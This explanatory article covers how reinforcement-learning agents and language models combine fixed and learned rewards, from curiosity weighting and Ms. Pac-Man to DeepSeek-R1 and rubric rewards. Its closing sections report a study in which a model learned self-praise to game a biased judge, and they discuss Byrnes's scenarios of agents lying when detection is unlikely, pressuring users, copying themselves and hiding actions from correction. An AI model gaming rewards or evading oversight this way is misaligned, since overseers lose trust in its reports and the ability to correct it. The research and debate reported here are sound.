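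*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) describes an agent that multiplies the benefits of an action by the weights of its needs, and reports good results on a test platform built on the game *Doom*. In one version, the agent chooses the weights and the action together, looking for the pair with the highest expected reward. Because the weights are chosen to maximize a reward that they help determine, the agent has a reason to give the most weight to whichever need is easiest to satisfy. For example, a hungry animal that chose its weights this way might give more weight to thirst because there was a stream nearby.

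### Putting the task first

Chen and colleagues instead let the agent seek novelty only if this doesn't lower its game score. Formally, the agent maximises the sum of both rewards, provided it scores as highly as the best possible agent that optimises only for the score.

Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the program trains two policies side by side. One maximises only the game score. The other, the mixed policy, maximises

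(1 + m) × game score + novelty

where m is a number that the program adjusts:

m ← m − step size × (score of the mixed policy − score of the score-only policy)

Suppose the mixed policy scores 80, the score-only policy scores 100, and the step size is 0.01. The difference is −20, so m rises by 0.2 and the game score counts more. If the mixed policy scores higher, m falls and novelty counts more. To save time, the program estimates the difference from one policy's experience, which is accurate only while the two policies behave similarly.

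On the map with the corridor, m fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent was still looking for the reward at the top, and rose after the agent found it. In most Atari games m also rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end, and the score then jumped. A schedule that always reduces exploration over time would not have allowed this late drop in m.

Across the 61 games, the method had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent that received only the game score and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose novelty weight fell on a fixed schedule. In a smaller set of games, it also did better than agents with a fixed β tuned for each game. A rival method kept two policies similar but did not require the mixed policy to match the other's score. It was no better than a fixed weight, so the requirement itself seems to matter.

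The method's gain came mostly from avoiding harm. In the games where novelty helped, its average relative score was 436, compared with 427 for a well-scaled fixed weight, and the margins of error were in the hundreds. The results were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues used a different curiosity reward.

The method suits an agent whose only real aim is a higher score, because novelty is then useful only as a means to that aim. It is less suitable when both rewards matter in themselves. For example, an animal that needs both food and water must sometimes drink even when doing so means getting less food.

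### Adding a third reward

Designers can also combine a programmed reward for exploring with a reward that the agent learns. Dilith Jayakody, Domenic Rosati and Janarthanan Rajendran tried this in a study that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) published in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers. Their agents played *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to give each other hints. The reward was

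r = a × game score + b × learned reward + c × novelty

with a, b and c adding up to 1. The agent adjusted the learned reward by gradient ascent to raise the game score. This requires some experience of scoring, and the researchers expected novelty to help the agent get it.

They tried a range of weights, then trained each kind of agent ten more times with the best ones. For the three-part sum, the best weights were 0.495 for the score, 0.01 for the learned reward and 0.495 for novelty.

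| Compared with the three-part sum | p-value |
|---|---|
| Game score only | 0.013 |
| Game score and learned reward | 0.011 |
| Game score and novelty | 0.061 |

The three-part sum had the highest average score. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The last row tests whether the learned reward adds anything to the other two, and its p-value is just above 0.05. Without novelty, the learned reward made little difference to the score. The study is therefore better evidence for rewarding novelty than for adding a learned reward, although ten runs could easily miss a modest benefit from the learned reward.

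The weights are also a poor measure of how much each reward influenced the agent. The novelty reward shrinks almost to nothing as the game becomes familiar, so its weight of 0.495 mattered mainly at the start.

### A separate estimate for each reward

Keeping rewards apart can make each of them easier to predict. In the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and fruit and avoiding ghosts. The total future score depends on the position of everything in the maze, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possible arrangements, but the value of reaching one particular spot depends only on the player's position and direction, which have about a thousand combinations.

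van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and its own value estimates. To choose a move, the program adds up the estimates for each possible move and takes the one with the highest total. These were its scores:

| Player | Usual starting point | Random starting points |
|---|---|---|
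| Separate estimates | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard program given the positions of objects | 2,423 | 589 |

The last row shows that knowing where the objects were did not explain the success. But the program with separate estimates had other advantages, such as values for reaching each location, which it could reuse for any object there. Van Seijen and colleagues isolated the effect of separation better with a simpler test, a game of collecting five fruits on a grid. They gave the same neural network either one total reward or a separate reward for each possible fruit location, and the network did clearly better with separate rewards.

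An agent that keeps separate estimates must still weight them, which is the same problem as choosing β, except that the weights apply when the agent selects an action instead of during learning. An early version of the *Ms. Pac-Man* program reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts far outweighed those for eating, and the program had trouble finishing the level. The researchers rescaled the values for scoring points to lie between 0 and 1 and changed the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10.

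### When needs change

The advantage of keeping estimates apart is clearest when the weights change. Suppose an animal has three options. A leads to food, B leads to somewhere new, and C offers some of both. The table shows each option's total value under three sets of weights. The last column shows the highest single value for each option.

| Option | Food value | Novelty value | Equal weights (1, 1) | Hungry (1, 0.25) | Full (0.25, 1) | Highest single value |
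|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The animal chooses C when the weights are equal, A when it is hungry, and B when it is full. C has the highest total unless one weight is more than twice the other. The animal can switch between options without learning anything new, because only the weights change.

Suppose the animal had learned only the totals for equal weights, which are 6, 6 and 8. When it becomes hungry, the total for C should fall to 5, but the animal cannot calculate this because it never recorded how much of the 8 came from food. It has to learn the new total by experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for C drops below 6 only after it has chosen C eleven times.

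An agent could also follow whichever learner assigns the highest single value to any option. This rule never chooses C, because either A or B always offers more of the reward that matters most. That makes sense if compromises are useless, as when two sources of water lie in opposite directions and the midpoint is dry. Here, though, the agent gets a total of 6 instead of the 8 it would get from C.

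A single learner can avoid the delay if it knows its current needs. In the homeostatic model, for example, hunger is part of the animal's state. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Networks with Motivation* with an agent on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms with a different resource in each. The agent's need for a resource went up by 1 for every step it spent outside that room, up to a limit. When it entered the room, it received a reward equal to the need, which then dropped to zero.

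If the limit is high, the best plan is to walk around all four rooms, spending three steps in each. The agent enters each room after nine steps away and receives rewards of 9, 0 and 1, an average of 3.3 per step. Moving back and forth between two rooms gives only 1 per step. With a limit of 1, the long walk averages 0.67, so moving between two rooms is better.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks with different limits. When a network received the current needs as an input, it learned to go back and forth at low limits and to walk around at high ones. Without this input, only one network learned to walk around, although walking around was the best plan in about three-quarters of cases. The needs also recorded how long ago the agent had left each room, so some of the benefit may have come from this memory.

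The four rooms also show a weakness in the table of options. Multiplying separate values by the animal's present needs does not account for how those needs will change. If A's food value of 6 comes from three meals, a hungry animal overrates it, because it will be less hungry after the first. Shuvaev and colleagues' network learned to account for such changes when predicting rewards.

Other evidence favours keeping the learners apart. Hamidi and Deacon cite work by Dulberg and colleagues in which agents made up of several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single reward in complex, changing environments. This fits the example above, since a stored total is most likely to be out of date when needs or surroundings change. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about different features of an outcome instead of one overall error.

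### When separate estimates lead to bad choices

Suppose the animal can either take option C now or walk to a fork, where it must choose between A on the left and B on the right. We can ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic simple.

| How the animal values the fork | Food | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always turns left | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| It turns left half the time | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each learner counts on its own preferred turn | 6 | 6 | 12 |

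Whatever fixed policy the animal follows, adding the two separate values gives the same total as learning one value for the summed reward, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Van Seijen and colleagues prove this for an agent that moves at random.

The two methods give different results if each learner estimates value as though it will control later choices. The food learner values the fork at 6 because it would turn left, and the novelty learner also values it at 6 because it would turn right. Their total is 12, so the animal walks to the fork instead of taking C, which is worth 8. It can only turn one way there, so it gets 6. A single learner would have valued the fork at 6 and taken C.

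Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars addressed this problem in 2003. The solution is for each learner to predict its own reward given what the whole agent will do next. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) sets out the two update rules side by side. In both, learner n moves its estimate towards

rₙ + γQₙ(s′, a′)

where Qₙ(s′, a′) is its estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′. In van Seijen and colleagues' method, a′ is the best action for learner n alone. In a later method called RD², a′ is the action with the highest total across all learners.

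With this second rule, the separate targets add up to r + γ times the highest total value in s′, which is the target a single Q-learner would use for the summed reward. If the agent stores a separate number for every situation and action, the two designs will therefore make the same choices from the same experience. If the agent uses a neural network, their choices can still differ, because some quantities are easier to learn than others.

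Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that their totals could be wrong in order to make learning faster. In the fruit game, they got the best results by having each learner predict the reward it would get if the agent moved at random. The separate values then added up correctly, but they were values for random movement rather than for the policy the agent followed. This worked because a fruit that is easy to reach by random moves is usually close. It would work less well at a fork where one wrong turn leads to a large penalty.

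### Novelty and money in people

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used separate learners to model how people explore. Participants moved through a network of images by clicking on one of three discs under each image. They had to find a goal image five times, and knew that the three goals paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One image on the route had a disc that led at random to one of 50 other images. These were a dead end, leading only to each other or back to the route.

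The researchers arranged the network so that each person always reached the same goal. Of the 57 people they analysed, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. After finding their goal once, the 2-franc group searched the longest for something better. They kept returning to the 50 random images, as much in the last round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring these images, although they had already found the best goal.

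They probably weren't just lost. When asked to draw the network afterwards, 30 of the 57 people correctly drew the whole path from the start to the last image before the goal.

The model has one learner for money and another for novelty. An image's novelty is the negative logarithm of how often it has appeared, so one that makes up 1% of the images seen so far has a novelty of about 4.6, and one that makes up 25% has about 1.4. For each action, the model computes

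β₁ × money value + β₂ × novelty value

and makes actions with a higher total more likely. The weights could change after the first goal and could differ between the three groups, so the model allowed for people who hoped to find a better goal.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also tried replacing novelty with surprise, information gained about the network, or no extra reward. Novelty best explained most people's choices. By the last round, the model predicted over 60% of individual choices correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. People who only wanted information should have lost interest in the random images, while those who liked novelty could go on enjoying them.

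This is good evidence that people in the task valued novelty as well as money. It is weaker evidence that they learned the two values separately, because every version with an extra reward had two learners, and none added money and novelty first and then learned from the sum. The models also had up to 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers see the models as summaries of behaviour that may not match how people think.

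### Preferences no single reward can express

Having several needs does not by itself rule out a single reward, as the homeostatic model shows. Any weight that depends on the situation can also become part of the reward function. According to Hamidi and Deacon, Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single reward is enough exactly when the agent's preferences meet five conditions. Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things can break at least two of them.

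One condition is that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Some people think that justice and mercy cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from thinking that they are equally good. If two outcomes had equal rewards, slightly improving one would make it better than the other. But a person who cannot choose between a just sentence and a merciful one may still be unable to choose if the just sentence becomes slightly fairer. Giving each outcome a single number cannot reproduce this pattern. Hamidi and Deacon see the same thing in evolution, where grass and grasshoppers both survive in their own ways and neither is better overall.

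Under another condition, called independence, an agent that prefers X to Y should still prefer X when there is the same chance that a third outcome will replace either one. A limit on average risk can break this rule. Suppose an animal can forage safely for 2 units of food, or go somewhere dangerous for 10 units with a 10% risk of injury. It wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 5%.

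Always taking the dangerous trip breaks the limit, so the animal prefers the safe trip to the dangerous one. But it prefers a coin toss between the two to either trip, since this gives 6 units of food on average with a 5% risk. This violates independence, under which an animal that prefers the safe trip to the dangerous one should also prefer the safe trip to the coin toss.

No fixed penalty for risk solves this. If the reward subtracts k units of food for each percentage point of risk, the dangerous trip is worth 10 − 10k and the safe one is worth 2. The animal always takes the dangerous trip if k is below 0.8 and never takes it if k is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, both trips and every mixture of them are worth 2, so it has no reason to stop at taking the dangerous trip half the time. An agent could get close to half by raising k whenever its average risk went above 5% and lowering it otherwise,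 much as Chen and colleagues adjust m, but its reward would then no longer be fixed.

Hamidi and Deacon think such limits are common in animals because a body that gets too hot or too dry will die. But death also ends all future reward, so an animal that maximised its total reward would already avoid deadly risks. It would need a separate limit only if it had some other reason to stay below a certain level of risk.

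Separate value estimates have the same limits if the agent adds them with fixed weights, because the total is again a single number. They help only if the agent combines them differently. Suppose A is worth (10, 0), B is worth (0, 10) and C is still worth (4, 4). No positive weights make C the best, because the average of A and B is (5, 5), so at least one of them always has a higher total than C. An agent that required at least 3 of each reward would choose C. For a single choice, it could do this with one number if it scored each option by the smaller of its two values. Over many steps, it would also have to keep track of how much of each reward it had already collected. Hamidi and Deacon cite a proof by Miura that several separate rewards can express strictly more goals than one.

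### A fair comparison

The studies so far differ in too many ways to show which design is better. The *Ms. Pac-Man* program had extra knowledge, Chen and colleagues compared only ways of weighting one extra reward, and Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test a single learner. A fair comparison would use networks of the same size, with the same experience and the same effort spent on tuning. It would include at least four agents:

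| Agent | What it should do well | Where it should do badly |
|---|---|---|
| One value for the sum, with fixed weights | Tasks where needs stay the same | After needs change |
| One value for the sum, with current needs as an input | Needs like those it met in training | Combinations of needs it has never met |
| Separate values, each learner assuming control | Fast learning in large worlds | Forks where the rewards conflict |
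| Separate values, all based on the agent's actual next action | New needs, and forks | Tasks where needs change as a result of its own actions |

The tasks should include forks and sudden changes of need, and researchers should score the agents on the same total reward. They should measure how well each agent performs after long training and how quickly it recovers from a change. If the second agent adapted to unfamiliar needs as quickly as the fourth, researchers would have little reason to keep the values apart. If it needed many more steps to adapt, separation would be worth the extra memory in any agent whose needs often change.

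To study this in people, researchers could start by fitting a single-learner model to Modirshanechi and colleagues' public data. A new experiment could then double the payment for every goal halfway through. A person with separate values could give money more weight immediately, even in parts of the network far from any goal. A person with one stored total would adjust first near the goals and only later elsewhere. Participants would have to choose quickly, because with time to plan they could work out the new totals whether they stored separate values or one total.

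## How today's AI systems mix fixed and learned rewards

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn from combined rewards. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns, without rewards, to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

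### Where a language model's rewards come from

A language model's closest equivalent to an innate reward is a fixed check, a program its trainers write to compare the model's final answer with the correct one or run its code on a set of tests. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, reinforcement learning researcher Emma Jordan explains that maths and code suit reward-based training because they have verifiable answers, while what people like to read is subjective.

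To reward subjective qualities, trainers often use a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people or other AI systems will prefer. The language model does not learn this reward itself, so the reward counts as innate for the language model if trainers finish the reward model before reinforcement learning starts.

A language model might also develop a reward of its own. For example, if passing tests had often led to reward, the model might come to value passing them for its own sake, as the scientist may have done with successful experiments. Trainers can inspect a fixed check and query a reward model, but they would have to infer this third kind of reward from the language model's behaviour or internal workings.

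### DeepSeek's recipe

The Chinese company DeepSeek described the rewards it used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with only two rewards, both fixed checks, added together with equal weight. One rewarded a correct answer, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning between two markers so that readers could tell it apart from the answer.

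The learning rule compares answers to the same question. If r is an answer's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16, but four are enough to show how this works. Suppose each check gives 1 or 0:

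| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with markers | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Correct, without markers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with markers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without markers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

With equal weights, a correct answer without markers gets the same total reward as a wrong one with them. But this matters only while the model is learning the format. Once every answer has the markers, the format reward adds 1 to each total and to the average, so it cancels out and only accuracy distinguishes the answers. Multiplying both rewards by ten would have no effect, because each total's difference from the average is divided by the standard deviation, and both would be ten times larger.

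During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this kind of question because it had found that language models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-reasoning. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the company therefore added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If each of the other two rewards is at most 1, a correct, well-formatted answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language gets 2.5, more than the 2 for a wrong but well-formatted answer with all its reasoning in the right language.

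DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept its language consistent and its maths results about the same, but made its coding results slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the coding loss because people prefer readable text.

DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it in four stages, alternating between example answers and reinforcement learning. They used reward models only at the end. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. The earlier model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept winning and losing answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.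 The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

Each general question belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the answer. DeepSeek therefore did not have to weight helpfulness against safety for any single question, although the mix of questions still affected the balance between them.

The last stage had 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. They had seen the helpfulness reward rise while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. These were the model's scores after each stage:

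| After | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Fixed checks and language reward | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| More examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| All rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers one model's answers to another's. DeepSeek-R1's first round of reinforcement learning mostly improved mathematics, while the last mostly improved these preference scores. But the helpfulness model had been trained on an AI judge's comparisons in Arena-Hard's format, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to AI judges' preferences. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 also tied for first in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models.

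### Discounting one reward but not another

DeepSeek's rewards did not depend directly on how long the model took to reach an answer. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, made correct answers worth less after longer reasoning:

R = γᴷ × correctness reward + formatting reward

K is the number of tokens in the reasoning. If γ is 0.999, the reward for a correct answer is 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.67 after 400, but the formatting reward stays the same. This encourages shorter reasoning without reducing the incentive to follow the format.

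Ayoub and colleagues call correctness an extrinsic reward and formatting an intrinsic one. This use of "intrinsic" is looser than usual, because a program outside the model can check both from the finished text, whereas a curiosity reward depends on the agent's own predictions.

Too strong a discount can make a less accurate method score higher. Suppose a model can reason for 400 tokens and be right 90% of the time, or for 100 tokens and be right 80% of the time. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 per token, the long method scores 0.60 and the short one 0.72. With γ at 0.9999, they score 0.86 and 0.79. The long method scores higher when γ is above about 0.9996.

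Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the model has a finite number of policies to choose from, reasoning has a maximum length, and the only reward is 1 for a correct answer. Above the threshold, the best policy is the one with the shortest reasoning among those with the highest accuracy. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this policy.

In practice, they looked for the γ that gave the shortest answers without reducing accuracy in training. These are some of their results on separate test questions:

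| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became about a fifth to a third shorter, usually with little change in accuracy. Because the discounted models wrote shorter answers, the researchers sometimes let them write more answers during training, so the comparison does not fully isolate the discount's effect.

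They also tried counting every token in the response towards K. This lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out the formatting markers or dropped zeros from the end of long numbers. The test supports counting only reasoning tokens, but it does not show what would happen if the formatting reward were smaller after long reasoning.

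### Lists of criteria as rewards

Many useful answers can't be checked by a fixed test. To score them, some developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the usual reward as a weighted sum of the answer's scores on each criterion. For medical advice, a rubric might give 0.5 for the right dose, 0.3 for a warning about side effects and 0.2 for plain language. An answer with the right dose in plain language but no warning would get 0.7.

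A rubric makes it easier to see why an answer scored well, but *Autorubric* (2026) notes that no program can verify the scores the way it can verify a sum. The paper also reports a small test in which a model learned from rubrics with about seven criteria each. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. This probably overstates the improvement, since the 30 comes from whichever of ten versions of the model scored best on those same 81 questions.

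Developers can also combine fixed and learned parts within the rubric. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model reviews the training and can add, delete, split or reweight criteria, but it cannot change a set of "anchor" criteria meant to stop the model in training from drifting too far. This is like an animal with a few innate rewards that experience can add to but not remove, except that in *AMARIS* a separate program makes the additions.

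Fixed checks can also train the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge first gets rewards for filling in a score sheet correctly and for giving the right scores. The right score for each criterion is the median of the scores from several leading language models. This reduces errors that only one model makes, but if all the models share a bias, the biased score would count as correct.

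### A model that learned to praise its own answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a judge has a bias. This is usually hard to measure because nobody knows an answer's true quality, and a judge may have several biases at once. They therefore added one on purpose:

reward = judge's quality score + 0.5 × bonus

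The bonus was 1 if the answer had a particular feature and 0 otherwise. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a poor answer (quality 0.4) with the feature gets 0.9, which beats a good answer (quality 0.8) without it.

The researchers tested four bonuses, which rewarded certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to collect the bonus while its quality score levelled off or fell. It did not learn to use blessings when following instructions or the special layout when answering health questions, perhaps because it rarely tried them.

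Wang and colleagues then tested the models on benchmarks for the same kinds of task:

| Training | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the bonus for self-praise, both scores ended up lower than before training. But on Arena-Hard, the model that had learned to praise itself while following instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI judge in that test shares some of the preferences they had planted. A second AI judge is therefore a poor safeguard if it has the same biases as the first.

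The model found some bonuses much sooner than others, at points ranging from step 68 to step 478 of training. It tended to find a bonus sooner when the feature it rewarded was already common in good answers, because training for quality then made that feature more common too. There were only six cases, so this pattern is tentative.

The combined reward in the experiment was badly designed. It rose with self-praise even when quality fell, and the model learned to exploit this. DeepSeek's falling Codeforces results suggest that something similar can happen without a planted bias, but Wang and colleagues' experiment does not show how often it happens or how bad it usually is.

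The results show little about why the model praised itself. It might have come to treat self-praise as an end, or as a means to a high score. It might also have picked up a habit with no aim behind it, since training strengthens whatever earns reward. All three would produce the same boastful answers, so researchers would have to change the situation to tell them apart, as with the rats and their lights. For example, they could tell the model that a new judge dislikes self-praise and see whether it stopped boasting before any further training.

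### Learning which signals to reward

A human or AI judge usually scores an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. For example, an expert can guess from a recipe whether a cake will be good, but has weaker evidence than someone who eats it. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this prevents AI systems from discovering strategies that their judges fail to appreciate.

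"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that agents should learn over long periods from "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of their actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on the user's exam results. Users' reports of their own experience, such as how tired they are after exercise, would also count as grounded rewards.

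No single measurement would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest making the reward function a neural network. It would take in what the user says and what the agent observes, choose the relevant measurements and combine them into one number. Users would say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the network starts with

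r = 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep

with both measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant gets the user to walk late into the night, which gives 1 for steps and 0.3 for sleep, a reward of 0.86. A gentler plan that gives 0.6 and 0.9 would earn only 0.66. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes both weights to 0.5. The late walks now earn 0.65 and the gentler plan 0.75, so the assistant changes its advice.

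The agent learns to increase the measurements, and at a second level, the network learns which measurements lead to satisfied users. This resembles Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward function, with users' satisfaction in place of fitness. Silver and Sutton say a small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

A designer who rewards measurements such as steps walked or exam results can directly cause an agent to treat a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues showed that an agent can also learn this mistake from people's choices. The user wants to be healthy or to speak Spanish, and walking and passing exams are only means to those goals or signs of progress.

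### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes argues that agents trained this way would have dangerous motives. A capable agent that cared only about a user's fitness measurements might force the user to exercise. Learning to choose between combinations of measurements will not make the agent safe if every available combination gives it some reason to do harm.

User feedback has a similar weakness if it is the overall reward, because an agent can get good feedback by pressuring users. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines an agent that kidnaps users' families to get better feedback.

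He is especially worried about what he calls "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its results. With such rewards, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a lie earns the agent a reward of 1, but brings a penalty of 10 if the trainers notice. If they notice with probability q, the lie is worth 1 − 10q on average, which is positive whenever q is below 0.1. Even if the penalty were 100, the agent would still gain on average from any lie with less than a 1% chance of detection.

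An agent's learned values may also diverge from its reward function, as they do in a person who refuses an addictive drug. Experience usually corrects the divergence, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself onto other computers or rewritten its own reward function.

Byrnes wants reward design to become a research field of its own. He thinks human social drives are a promising place to start, because they lead at least some people to care about others even when nobody is watching. On his account, these drives respond partly to a person's thoughts, so a similar reward for an AI system would require a way to read its internal states.

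Another of Byrnes's ideas is to stop or limit changes to an agent's desires before it learns to exploit every error in the reward function. The agent's desires would then depend more on what it happened to experience first, and might lead it astray in unfamiliar situations. He has also sketched an agent that gives each plan one score for achieving its task and another for keeping humans in control, then combines the two. If it averaged the scores, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a loss of human control. Requiring a minimum score for control would prevent this if the agent could judge control accurately. Byrnes does not claim to have a complete solution.

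Developers may not need a perfect reward function from the start. Silver and Sutton expect users' feedback to reveal and correct mistakes as the agent learns. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix them, since few people would pay for an assistant that kept gaming its reward.

Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works now and will for some time. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. So the disagreement is partly about whether developers will notice serious mistakes while they can still correct them.

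Wang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern even though the model was small and may not have been planning anything. The total reward kept rising as the quality score stalled or fell, so a trainer who watched only the total would have thought the answers were improving. The researchers saw the problem because they recorded the bonus and the quality score separately. A trainer who did not already know about the bias could not have separated the two and would have needed another measure of quality, as DeepSeek had with Codeforces.
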